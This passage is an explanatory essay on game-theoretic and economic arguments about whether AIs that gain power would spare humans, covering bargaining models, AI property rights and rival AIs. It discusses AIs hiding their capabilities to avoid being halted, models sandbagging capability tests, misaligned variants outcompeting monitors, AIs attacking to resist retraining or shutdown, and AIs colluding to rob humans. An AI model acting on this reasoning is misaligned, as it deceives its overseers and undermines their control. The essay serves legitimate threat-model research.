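(1 − α) × its output + α × human welfare,

where α, its degree of care, runs from 0 for complete indifference to 1 for perfect alignment. Suppose the AI is fully independent. Leaving humans the share h costs it κh paperclips and gives them a welfare of 0.63, which it would otherwise take away. That is worth it only if α × 0.63 is at least (1 − α) × κh, so

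α ≥ κh / (κh + 0.63).

Mohseni proves that this minimum holds however the two sides bargain. If the AI can dictate terms, it needs to care even more, because it may prefer leaving humans a tenth to leaving them nothing but prefer leaving them a twentieth to either. A twentieth is too little if humans need a tenth, as the table again assumes.

| AI's capability (κ) | Minimum care under any bargaining | Care needed if the AI dictates terms |
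|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.994 | 0.996 |

These exact figures mean little, because α weighs paperclips against human welfare and changes if either is measured in different units. In any units, the required α approaches 1 as κh grows. The calculation also assumes that the AI cares about real human welfare, but training might instead make it care about something measurable, such as how satisfied people say they are. If this measure tracks welfare only half as strongly as it should, an AI with a nominal α of 0.95 bargains like one with an α of 0.90, which is too low once κ reaches 100.

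### Halting, hiding and copying

Humans might stop the transition before they lose their leverage. In Mohseni's version of the commitment problem, they can halt development after one period and keep their current terms. In the earlier two-year example, they could only attack. They halt if they expect worse terms later, even when a more capable AI could have made both sides better off. If the AI could commit to leaving them a large enough share later, they would let development continue and those gains would not be lost.

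Partial alignment can make wasteful halts more common. In a computed example, the AI's capability rises from 2 to 100 between the periods. If the AI does not care about humans, humans halt wastefully in 65% of the later situations considered. If α, which measures how much the AI cares about humans, is 0.8, the share rises to 86%, because a fairly caring AI gives humans such good terms at first that they have more to lose. The share falls to 43% when α is 0.99, and to zero when α is 0.998 or higher.

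Humans also have to know when to halt. Suppose they would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable, and such AIs are rare enough that humans let apparently weak ones continue. A highly capable AI then gains by looking weak if hiding costs it less than

(1 − the chance of detection) × the value of continuing.

Suppose a rule halts any AI that tests show to be capable, and an AI values continuing to operate at 10. If tests catch 30% of AIs that hide their capabilities, hiding has an expected benefit of 7, so the AI will hide if the drawbacks amount to less than that. If the drawbacks amount to 3, tests that caught 80% would make hiding pointless, because its expected benefit would fall to 2. Well-aligned AIs have the same motive to hide, so hiding isn't evidence of misalignment. Mohseni therefore advises against halting AIs solely for being capable. Researchers can already get language models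 to underperform deliberately on capability tests.

Even AIs that care enough about humans to leave them resources might not stay common. Suppose that AI variants multiply in proportion to the resources they keep, and that aligned variants leave humans 10% of their resources while misaligned ones leave nothing. If monitors catch 30% of misaligned variants and take 20% of the resources of those they catch, misaligned variants lose 6% on average. Aligned variants give up 10%, so the misaligned ones multiply faster.

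Suppose instead that the monitors are AIs from the same population. They catch 90% of misaligned variants as long as nearly all the monitors are aligned, and they take half the resources of each one they catch. Misaligned variants then die out if they start below about 78% of the population and take over if they start above it. One generous AI would not prevent a takeover, because other AIs that cared a little could leave the giving to it. It would then grow more slowly than they did, and its gifts would become a shrinking share of total resources. Mohseni recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they watch.

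### Earth's share of sunlight

Humans with no leverage might still survive if the AI had to give up almost nothing to leave them alone. A common hope is that the solar system is so big that a superintelligence would not bother with Earth. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. Earth intercepts about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light, so the AI would give up that fraction of its energy by leaving a gap for sunlight to reach Earth.

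The same fraction of French businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77. Arnault could easily afford to send a stranger $77, but that gives him no reason to do it. The stranger could offer to sell him a biscuit for $77, but Arnault would buy it only if he wanted it and couldn't get one for less elsewhere.

Some readers replied that Arnault does give to charity, and that humanity needs only one Earth, not billions. Yudkowsky's point is that Arnault gives to causes he chooses, so an AI would have to choose human survival as one of its causes. If it did, keeping people alive would take little of the solar system's resources. Eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, roughly 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth, although growing food takes far more.

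Barnett objects, in the comments under *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, that even small losses from fighting would deter an AI if they exceeded what it stood to gain.

In the model, a fully independent AI leaves humans what they need if the share of resources they need, h, is smaller than the share the AI expects to lose by fighting, cA. If humans needed only the sunlight that reaches Earth, h would be 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's output. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything in an attack would then make the AI's expected loss more than twice its gain. But if the surviving humans might build a rival AI, leaving them alone would also be risky.

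Other commenters expected a superintelligence with advanced nanotechnology to kill everyone before anyone could respond, so it would lose almost nothing by attacking. Barnett answered that such technology would probably arrive gradually and spread widely, leaving time to develop defences. By then some people might have copied their minds into computers, where a biological virus could not kill them. One commenter added that the AI would gain more than the sunlight alone, because extra energy early on would reduce what it lost to the expansion of the universe.

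### Whether slight care would be enough

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks superintelligences might care a little about what happens to people. Carl Shulman largely agrees with him.

Christiano points out that humans, the only example so far of minds this intelligent, spend much more than a millionth of their resources on the interests of creatures too weak to demand anything. He therefore sees little basis for confidence that an AI would spend less than a trillionth of its resources on humans. An AI trained on human writing and rewarded for seeming kind might well have some kindness in its messy mixture of preferences. He still thinks a takeover would have about a 50% chance of killing billions of people.

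Nate Soares replies that an AI could care about humans in many ways, most of which would not give people lives they wanted. For example, it might grant careless wishes that end badly, or replace people with something it likes better.

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates how much an AI would give up by keeping humans alive. It would mainly lose time, because industrialising as fast as possible might boil the oceans or dismantle the biosphere, and it would have to slow down to avoid killing people. It would probably lose less than a month and well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Keeping only digital copies of people might take a trillionth of those resources. An AI that cared very slightly about people might therefore destroy Earth but keep its inhabitants in a shelter or as digital copies on a computer.

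According to the notes, there is about an 85% chance that AIs have at least this slight motive, and about a 20% chance that it fails to protect humans even if they do. An impatient AI might refuse to wait a month, AIs racing one another might be unable to wait, and an AI might never get round to something it cared about so little. Together, these guesses imply roughly a 70% chance that AIs care at least slightly about humans and that this protects them.

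Slight care for people would not stop an AI from killing them during the takeover if this improved its chance of winning. If misaligned AIs take over, Redwood Research expects about half of all people to die and puts the chance of extinction at about 25%. These estimates are rough and depend heavily on the 85%. One reader of the notes put the chance of slight care at no more than 10 to 15%, which would lower the 70% to about 12% at most. Both figures include the possibility that aliens would compensate the AI for sparing humans.

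Mohseni's results seem to rule out an AI sparing humans because it cares about them slightly, since they require α to be close to 1. Part of the disagreement is about how to measure "slightly". Suppose an AI values every paperclip equally. Earth's sunlight would make it the same number of paperclips whether it owned one star or a billion, so growing richer would not make it more willing to give up that sunlight. It would do so only if it valued human welfare more than all the paperclips the sunlight could make.

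Suppose the AI sets aside a trillionth of its resources for humans, however much it has. If it had only the Sun, that share would equal about a 450th of the sunlight that falls on Earth, so it would need about 450 stars like the Sun for the share to cover all of that light. But the AI would have to spare Earth before it reached the other stars, so it would also have to be patient.

### Goals that can be satisfied

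An AI might behave in this second way if each extra paperclip mattered less to it than the one before. Mohseni's strongest conclusion relies on the opposite premise, that the AI's goals are insatiable. Under this premise, the value of extra resources to the AI grows without limit relative to their value to humans at the share h. He tested thousands of combinations of the model's quantities with and without this premise. Where the AI was highly independent, had strong bargaining power and could hurt humans badly, the median α required was 0.984 with the premise and 0.511 without it.

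Growth could have a similar effect. If s rises as fast as κ, so that AI improves human uses of resources as quickly as its own, the care required of an AI that dictates terms can stay at about 0.73 indefinitely. Mohseni accepts this but doubts it would last, because technology can only reduce the land, food and energy people need so far.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect most AIs to be insatiable. *Can the AI be satisfied*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI with many goals will be insatiable if it can never fully achieve one of them. A person can have enough oxygen and still want to keep improving the world. Even an AI that only wanted a particular car to be red could keep checking and guarding it forever, like Bostrom's machine with its paperclip.

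The more goals an AI has, the more likely it is to have one that can never be satisfied, but also the more likely it is to want humans to survive. If its other goals were satisfied, its treatment of Earth would depend on which of these two mattered more to it at the margin. A weak wish to keep people alive might outweigh an even weaker wish for more paperclips.

There is some evidence about whether AIs stop when they have enough. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky describes a 2024 security test in which OpenAI's o1 had to break into a program that had failed to start. The model found another flaw in the test system, started the program and had it print the answer. He also mentions Stockfish, a chess program that contests every pawn. One commenter replied that KataGo, a Go program, sometimes passes when it predicts it will win whether it moves or not.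 An AI that was similarly indifferent to extra resources might leave Earth alone, but it would have no particular reason to.

Companies might also prefer tenacious AIs. Yudkowsky says that if an AI escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would call it a failure and build another. He adds that a lazy AI might build a successor that was not lazy, because that could be the easiest way to meet its modest goal.

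Forethought wants companies to train AIs to have preferences with strongly diminishing returns, and thinks the AIs would probably keep these preferences on reflection. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes giving AIs what they want when this takes few resources. For example, an AI that wanted a high score from an automated grader could be given one. According to the essay, it is quite plausible that many unintended motives will be this easy to satisfy. These motives become dangerous when escaping the developers' control is the best way to satisfy them.

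Even an AI with a limited goal might not let people correct it. Barnett has argued that an AI which no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees that people who want only food and comfort would be easy to satisfy if the AI's goal were limited. But people may also want to be able to correct the AI, which could interfere with a goal it had already achieved. Suppose that people care as much about control as about consumption, and the AI can dictate terms. If they would use full control to correct it half the time, its α, which measures how much it cares about people, must be at least 0.5 for it to let them keep that control. If they would always correct it, the minimum is 0.67. An AI must therefore care more about people to accept more effective oversight.

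### An AI that leaves humans alone

Mohseni accepts that if an AI could get everything it wanted without taking anything people use, a breakdown in bargaining would end the partnership but leave people as well off as they were before AI.

An AI with insatiable goals would want Earth's resources even if it had access to others, because it could take both. *If Anyone Builds It* compares this to people clearing chimpanzees' forests, who don't hate chimpanzees and already have plenty of land elsewhere, but also want the wood. An AI that wanted only a few solar systems would still start on Earth, and the quickest way to reach them might make Earth uninhabitable.

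Very unequal partners sometimes stay together, and Mohseni argues that they do so because the stronger one needs the weaker one or controls its reproduction. Human cells need their mitochondria, which descend from free-living bacteria. *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism, lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do their essential work. Cattle and other domesticated animals survive on terms that their owners set, an arrangement people hope to avoid with AI.

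Mohseni assumes that the AI will become independent of humans and proves what follows. But if new work that only humans could do kept appearing, the AI might always depend on them to some extent. He also assumes that as the AI becomes more capable, it gains bargaining power and can do people more harm, while the damage people can do shrinks relative to its output. His argument further assumes that the AI's goals are insatiable, which he supports partly with the instrumental convergence thesis. Thorstad argues that none of the leading defences of that thesis establishes a version strong enough to show that AIs will disempower humanity.

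Another of these assumptions is that the damage humans can do will shrink. It could fail if institutions imposed heavy penalties for harming humans. Mohseni replies that someone would have to enforce the rules after humans had lost their leverage. The enforcer might be another AI, which would have to care about people. It might also be a constraint built into the AI, which he regards as a form of alignment. If AIs remained obedient tools, people's safety would depend on whether the AIs' owners cared about them.

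## Legal rights and rival AIs as protection for humans

Under current law, AI systems are property, and their owners may retrain or delete them at will. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein think this makes war more likely. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), they propose giving AIs three rights that companies already have: to make contracts, to own property and to sue anyone who harms them.

### Why each side would attack under present law

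Suppose a company's AI has goals that overlap with the company's by 40%. The company would do better to replace it with an AI whose goals overlap by 80%. An AI that foresees this has reason to resist. It also has reason to disable the police and the government, since they would side with the company.

Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which each side chooses once, either to attack the other side or to leave it alone ("ignore"). Attacking means trying to disempower the other side permanently, which for humans includes shutting the AI down or retraining it. In each cell below, the AI's payoff comes first.

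| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI ignores | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

Whatever humans do, the AI gets more by attacking: 1,000 instead of 0 if they attack, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if they don't. The same is true for humans. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

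A treaty would not help, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. Threatening to punish the AI would not help either, because it already expects its owner to shut it down.

A right not to be deleted works only for some payoffs. Suppose a surprise attack is worth 5,000, and humans may exploit the AI but must leave it 1,500. The AI then does better by obeying than by fighting for 1,000, and humans get 3,500, more than they would get by ignoring it. But if a surprise attack is worth only 3,999, no such bargain exists. Humans would have to leave the AI more than 1,000 to stop it from fighting, so they would get less than the 3,000 they could get by ignoring it, and the AI attacks if humans ignore it.

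### How small trades could add up to peace

Contracts create new value instead of transferring it from one side to the other. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time. Without a court, each side would be tempted to take what it was owed and give nothing back. A court removes the advantage of cheating, and it would survive the breach of a deal this small, so it could still enforce the contract.

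In the model, each completed deal is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 deals, each has gained 5,001, more than the 5,000 it could have had from a surprise attack.

This calculation leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein write that including it would in general only increase the number of deals needed, but that is true only if both sides are patient enough. If γ is the discount factor from one deal to the next, an endless series of deals is worth 3/(1 − γ), which is more than 5,000 only if γ is above 0.9994. An AI with a γ of 0.999 would value all its future deals at 3,000, so it would attack. Frequent trade makes the condition easier to meet. With one deal a day, a discount factor of 0.9994 per deal is equivalent to about 0.8 per year.

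The model also gives an attacker 5,000 in total, whether it attacks on the first day or after ten thousand deals. A real AI could trade for years, keep what it had earned and then attack. Humans would therefore be safe only while future deals were worth more to the AI than an attack, and that becomes less likely as the AI grows stronger and finds human work less useful.

Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But in both cases, each group could hurt the other and had something the other wanted.

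Even when both sides would gain most from peace, each will attack if it expects the other to. Suppose peace is worth 6,000 to the AI and the other payoffs stay the same. Trading is then its better choice only if it thinks humans are less than 50% likely to attack. If peace is worth 20,000, that threshold rises to about 94%. Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights before AIs become dangerous, partly to reassure the AIs. Humans could take all the value of a weak AI's work, so giving up a share would be a credible signal that they meant to cooperate.

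### AIs too strong for the argument

The proposal, like Goldstein's paper on war, does not cover the most powerful AIs, which would risk almost nothing by attacking and have no use for human work. If the first candidates for rights are that powerful, Salib and Goldstein write, "We are dead either way." They expect comparative advantage to keep human work useful for longer than many people think, unless energy runs short, an exception Noah Smith also makes.

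Rights could also help an AI become that powerful. It could spend its earnings on computing power, weapons or political influence until humans were sure to lose a war they might have won earlier.

Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights. The law might forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight or to invest in weapons, and require them to report how they use computing power. AIs would have no right to copy themselves freely. Fines could deter an AI that owned property, because it would have something to lose. Humans might also build a system that could cripple the production of advanced chips after a takeover. All these measures require humans to notice when an AI breaks the rules and to be able to respond.

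### Barnett's case for legal freedoms

Barnett proposes something similar for AIs that can plan and act for themselves but cannot yet take over. Because their owners could modify them or switch them off, misaligned AIs would try to escape or ask for more freedom. He suggests granting some of what they ask for, such as ownership of their own labour. They would then have less reason to hide their goals. Barnett's paperclip-maker, for instance, could buy its paperclips openly.

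If AIs turned out to be aligned, humans would lose little from the policy, because the AIs could give their earnings away. Barnett would combine it with technical controls, and he accepts that it would not work on an AI that valued theft for its own sake.

One critic replied that an AI has reason to look for ways to cheat, whatever limits the law sets. Owning property would let the AI make more paperclips, but secretly starting a pandemic might let it make even more. Suppose a pandemic would double the AI's wealth, but there is a 40% chance that investigators would trace the crime and take everything it owns. A risk-neutral AI would go ahead, because it would end up with 1.2 times its present wealth on average, but an AI whose utility was the square root of its wealth would not.

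The critic also doubted that Fearon's argument for a settlement would help. The AI might gain from secretly starting a pandemic even if it could not openly threaten one. If it did make the threat and humans gave in, it could then demand more.

Barnett answered that people rarely try such schemes because societies punish them, and that if cheating reliably worked, others would copy it until it became normal. The critic thought Barnett underrated people's desire to fit in, which an AI might not share. Legal rights give an AI more to lose if investigators catch it, but they don't make the AI easier to catch, and a superintelligence would probably be very good at hiding its crimes.

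### Whether AIs would enforce the law themselves

Mohseni objected that someone has to enforce the law after humans lose their leverage. Robin Hanson argues that AIs would do it, because they need law to keep the peace among themselves. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he compares living with very capable AIs to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees don't need the locals to share their values or want their skills, but they need them to respect property. *Seek Peace, Not Values* adds that modest savings today could keep many of a person's descendants alive among richer rivals if property rights stay secure.

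*Might Law Save Us from Uncaring AI* explains how law could protect humans even from AIs that don't care about them. Law exists when most of the power in a society is committed to helping whoever comes under attack. An AI that wanted to rob humans would have to persuade a majority to switch sides, and any AI it approached might report it. If each has a 5% chance of doing so, a plan that needs two allies has a 90% chance of staying secret, but one that needs 50 has only about an 8% chance. The AIs it approached would also have to worry that a majority that had robbed one minority might rob them next.

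Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* develops this into an argument for letting AIs own property. Unlike Salib and Goldstein, Assadi does not assume that AIs will want human labour. In a 2026 podcast interview (AXRP's *48*), he accepts a picture of the future in which AIs do essentially all the work and people live on income from land and companies.

Assadi asks why the other 49 US states don't take Alaska's wealth, which he puts at roughly $1 trillion. They could change the constitution and would easily win a civil war. He thinks they refrain partly out of affection for Alaskans, but mainly for an economic reason: if Alaskans could lose everything, nobody else's property would be safe either.

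In *Give AIs a Stake in the Future*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares humans to pensioners. Americans with six-figure salaries hand over roughly 20% of their income to old people, mostly strangers, because paying tax is easier than becoming an outlaw or emigrating. But pensioners can vote, and taxpayers expect to grow old themselves, whereas AIs will not turn into humans. A reader of the essay added that groups that lose all their economic power, such as the European aristocracy, rarely keep their political power.

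### Could AIs rob only humans?

Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs could respect one another's property without respecting anyone else's. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book, they point out that people who see a farmer take eggs from a hen don't conclude that he steals from his neighbours. AIs that see another AI take human property might likewise not conclude that it would steal from them.

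How much AIs would gain by robbing humans depends on how much humans own. Suppose the robbery made AIs trust one another less, so that they lost a fraction d of all wealth by fighting, guarding their property and investing less. As a group, they would gain only if d was smaller than the humans' share of wealth. If humans owned 1% and distrust destroyed 2%, the AIs would be worse off. If humans owned 90%, the AIs would gain unless distrust destroyed at least 90%.

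People would therefore be in most danger if they still owned nearly everything when AIs became strong enough to rob them. *If Anyone Builds It* compares this to a city whose laws give most of the property to mice. It is easy to predict that the human residents would change those laws, but hard to predict when.

AIs would lose little from distrust if they could all see where the robbery would stop. *Might Law Save Us from Uncaring AI* warns that a clear line between humans and AIs would make robbery more likely, because each AI would expect the others to join in and none would fear being next. Separate laws for humans and AIs would sharpen that line, while a wide variety of AIs, human-machine mixtures, and trade and friendship between the two groups would blur it.

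This is a problem for Salib and Goldstein. Giving AIs the same contract and property rights as people would blur the distinction between AIs and humans, but special duties and a ban on copying would restore it. Restrictions that keep AIs weak at first could later help them unite against humans. Denying them rights altogether might be worse, according to Assadi, who notes that slave revolts have often led to indiscriminate massacres. In 1804, after the Haitian Revolution, Haiti's ruler Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the killing of all the French there.

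### What happened when people took one group's property

Assadi's main example of economic collapse is Soviet Russia between 1918 and 1921. The Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned farmers' produce and banned private trade, and Lenin soon retreated from these policies. But they attacked nearly everyone's property, during a civil war, so the example is weak evidence of what happens when a majority robs one group.

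Portugal is a closer case. Salib and Goldstein quote the historian Pieter Emmer on the Inquisition, which took all the assets of the people it convicted and often pursued wealthy merchants of Jewish descent. Foreign merchants could not recover loans to anyone the Inquisition had imprisoned, so they became reluctant to do business with Portuguese merchants in general. Robbing one group made other people's property less secure, as Hanson's argument predicts. But this did not stop the Inquisition, which kept what it took while others bore much of the loss.

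Assadi argues that removing the Cherokee was a mistake even from a selfish point of view, because other tribes stopped trusting American offers and the wars that followed were expensive. But both problems arose in dealings with other tribes. Settlers kept buying and selling land among themselves, and the American economy grew quickly. This outcome fits Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction better than Hanson's.

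Conquerors have often let the conquered keep some property. Assadi mentions that some Indian royal houses kept their lands throughout British rule. But those princes helped Britain govern, and a superintelligence would not need such help. He concedes that taking everything may have been in the colonists' interest in Tasmania, where the population was small and had very simple technology and no authorities to negotiate with. He thinks AIs are more likely to behave like those colonists if humans suddenly face a separate and extremely powerful AI society.

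If AIs instead join human organisations gradually, Assadi expects their relationship with humans to be more like Amazon's with a man selling ice cream on a beach. Amazon is far more sophisticated but doesn't rob him. This has the same weakness as Barnett's comparison to a billionaire who pays his staff, because a government stronger than Amazon protects the ice-cream seller.

### Whether many AIs are safer than one

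Hanson's argument requires several AIs, because an AI stronger than everyone else combined would not need law. In January 2026, Assadi put the chance of AI software improving itself explosively, the usual route to a single dominant AI, at only 5–10%. *If Anyone Builds It* treats the number of AIs as hard to predict.

It is also unclear how to count rival AIs. Salib and Goldstein note that millions of copies of one system may act as a single decision-maker if they have the same goals and can coordinate. A world with a billion AIs might therefore contain only three independent parties.

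Rival AIs could help humans by competing for them, as in Thompson's model, where people move to a rival AI's territory. Patel expects that AIs trading with humans under human law would outgrow any that leave that system, because humans own the computers, factories and power contracts. This advantage would last only until AIs had built or bought enough of their own.

Rival AIs might also deter one another from attacking humans. Suppose three equally strong AIs each own 30 units of resources and humans own 10. If one AI took the humans' 10, it would have 40 and might threaten the other two, so those two have reason to defend the humans even if they don't care about them.

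But the three AIs could avoid this problem by splitting the 10 units equally. Similarly, rivalry between Russia, Prussia and Austria protected Poland until they agreed on shares, and between 1772 and 1795 they divided up the whole country without going to war with one another over it.

The AIs would still have to trust one another not to steal again. After splitting the humans' 10 units, each would own about 33, and any two could rob the third and gain nearly 17 each. An AI that thought it might be the next victim would do better to protect the humans' property than to take a third of it.

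*If Anyone Builds It* suggests that AIs could solve this problem by inspecting one another's minds, or by jointly building a new AI to represent them all. Humans could not safely join in, because they could not tell an honest design from one that would cheat them. Assadi replies that neural networks are opaque even to themselves, and that one of the builders could hide a back door in the joint AI. He expects AIs to coordinate better than people, but not perfectly. But they could rob humans without perfect coordination, as long as they trusted one another enough to make and keep one deal.

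### An AI that cannot control its own helpers

The economist Joshua Gans thinks an AI may have the same reason as humans to fear a more powerful AI. In the 2018 version of *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, he assumes that an AI can improve itself only by creating other AIs with specialised goals, and that to gain power it must create one whose goal is power.

Suppose an AI that makes paperclips and starts with no power considers switching on such a specialist. The specialist would soon be stronger than the paperclip-maker. It would take everyone's resources, including the paperclip-maker's, and use them to gain more power, so the paperclip-maker would end up with no paperclips. The paperclip-maker therefore leaves the specialist switched off. It can safely create research AIs, since they have no power either and would refuse to create a power-seeker for the same reason. It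 has to trade to get more metal.

Gans's proof assumes that the paperclip-maker would lose control. But if a specialist could stay loyal and give it 10,000 paperclips, compared with 100 from trade, it should take the risk if it thinks the chance of loyalty is more than 1%. Gans considers an AI that gives its specialist the goal of handing over whatever the specialist seizes. He suspects this would fail, because the specialist could never be sure that its job was finished and would keep accumulating power.

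He leaves open whether an AI could improve itself directly and keep its original goals. If it could, his model again allows it to take everything. It might also gain power by copying itself, since copies that shared its goal of making paperclips would have little reason to take resources from one another.

Gans concludes that if AIs restrain themselves in this way, they can obtain resources only through voluntary trade and so cannot make humans worse off. That is too strong, because AIs could still outbid people for farmland through voluntary trade. In VoxEU's *AI and the paperclip problem*, he warns that the greater risk may be a person who deliberately creates an AI to acquire power. AI self-restraint would not protect humans in that case, because a person would already have switched on the power-seeking AI that a paperclip-making AI would have left off.
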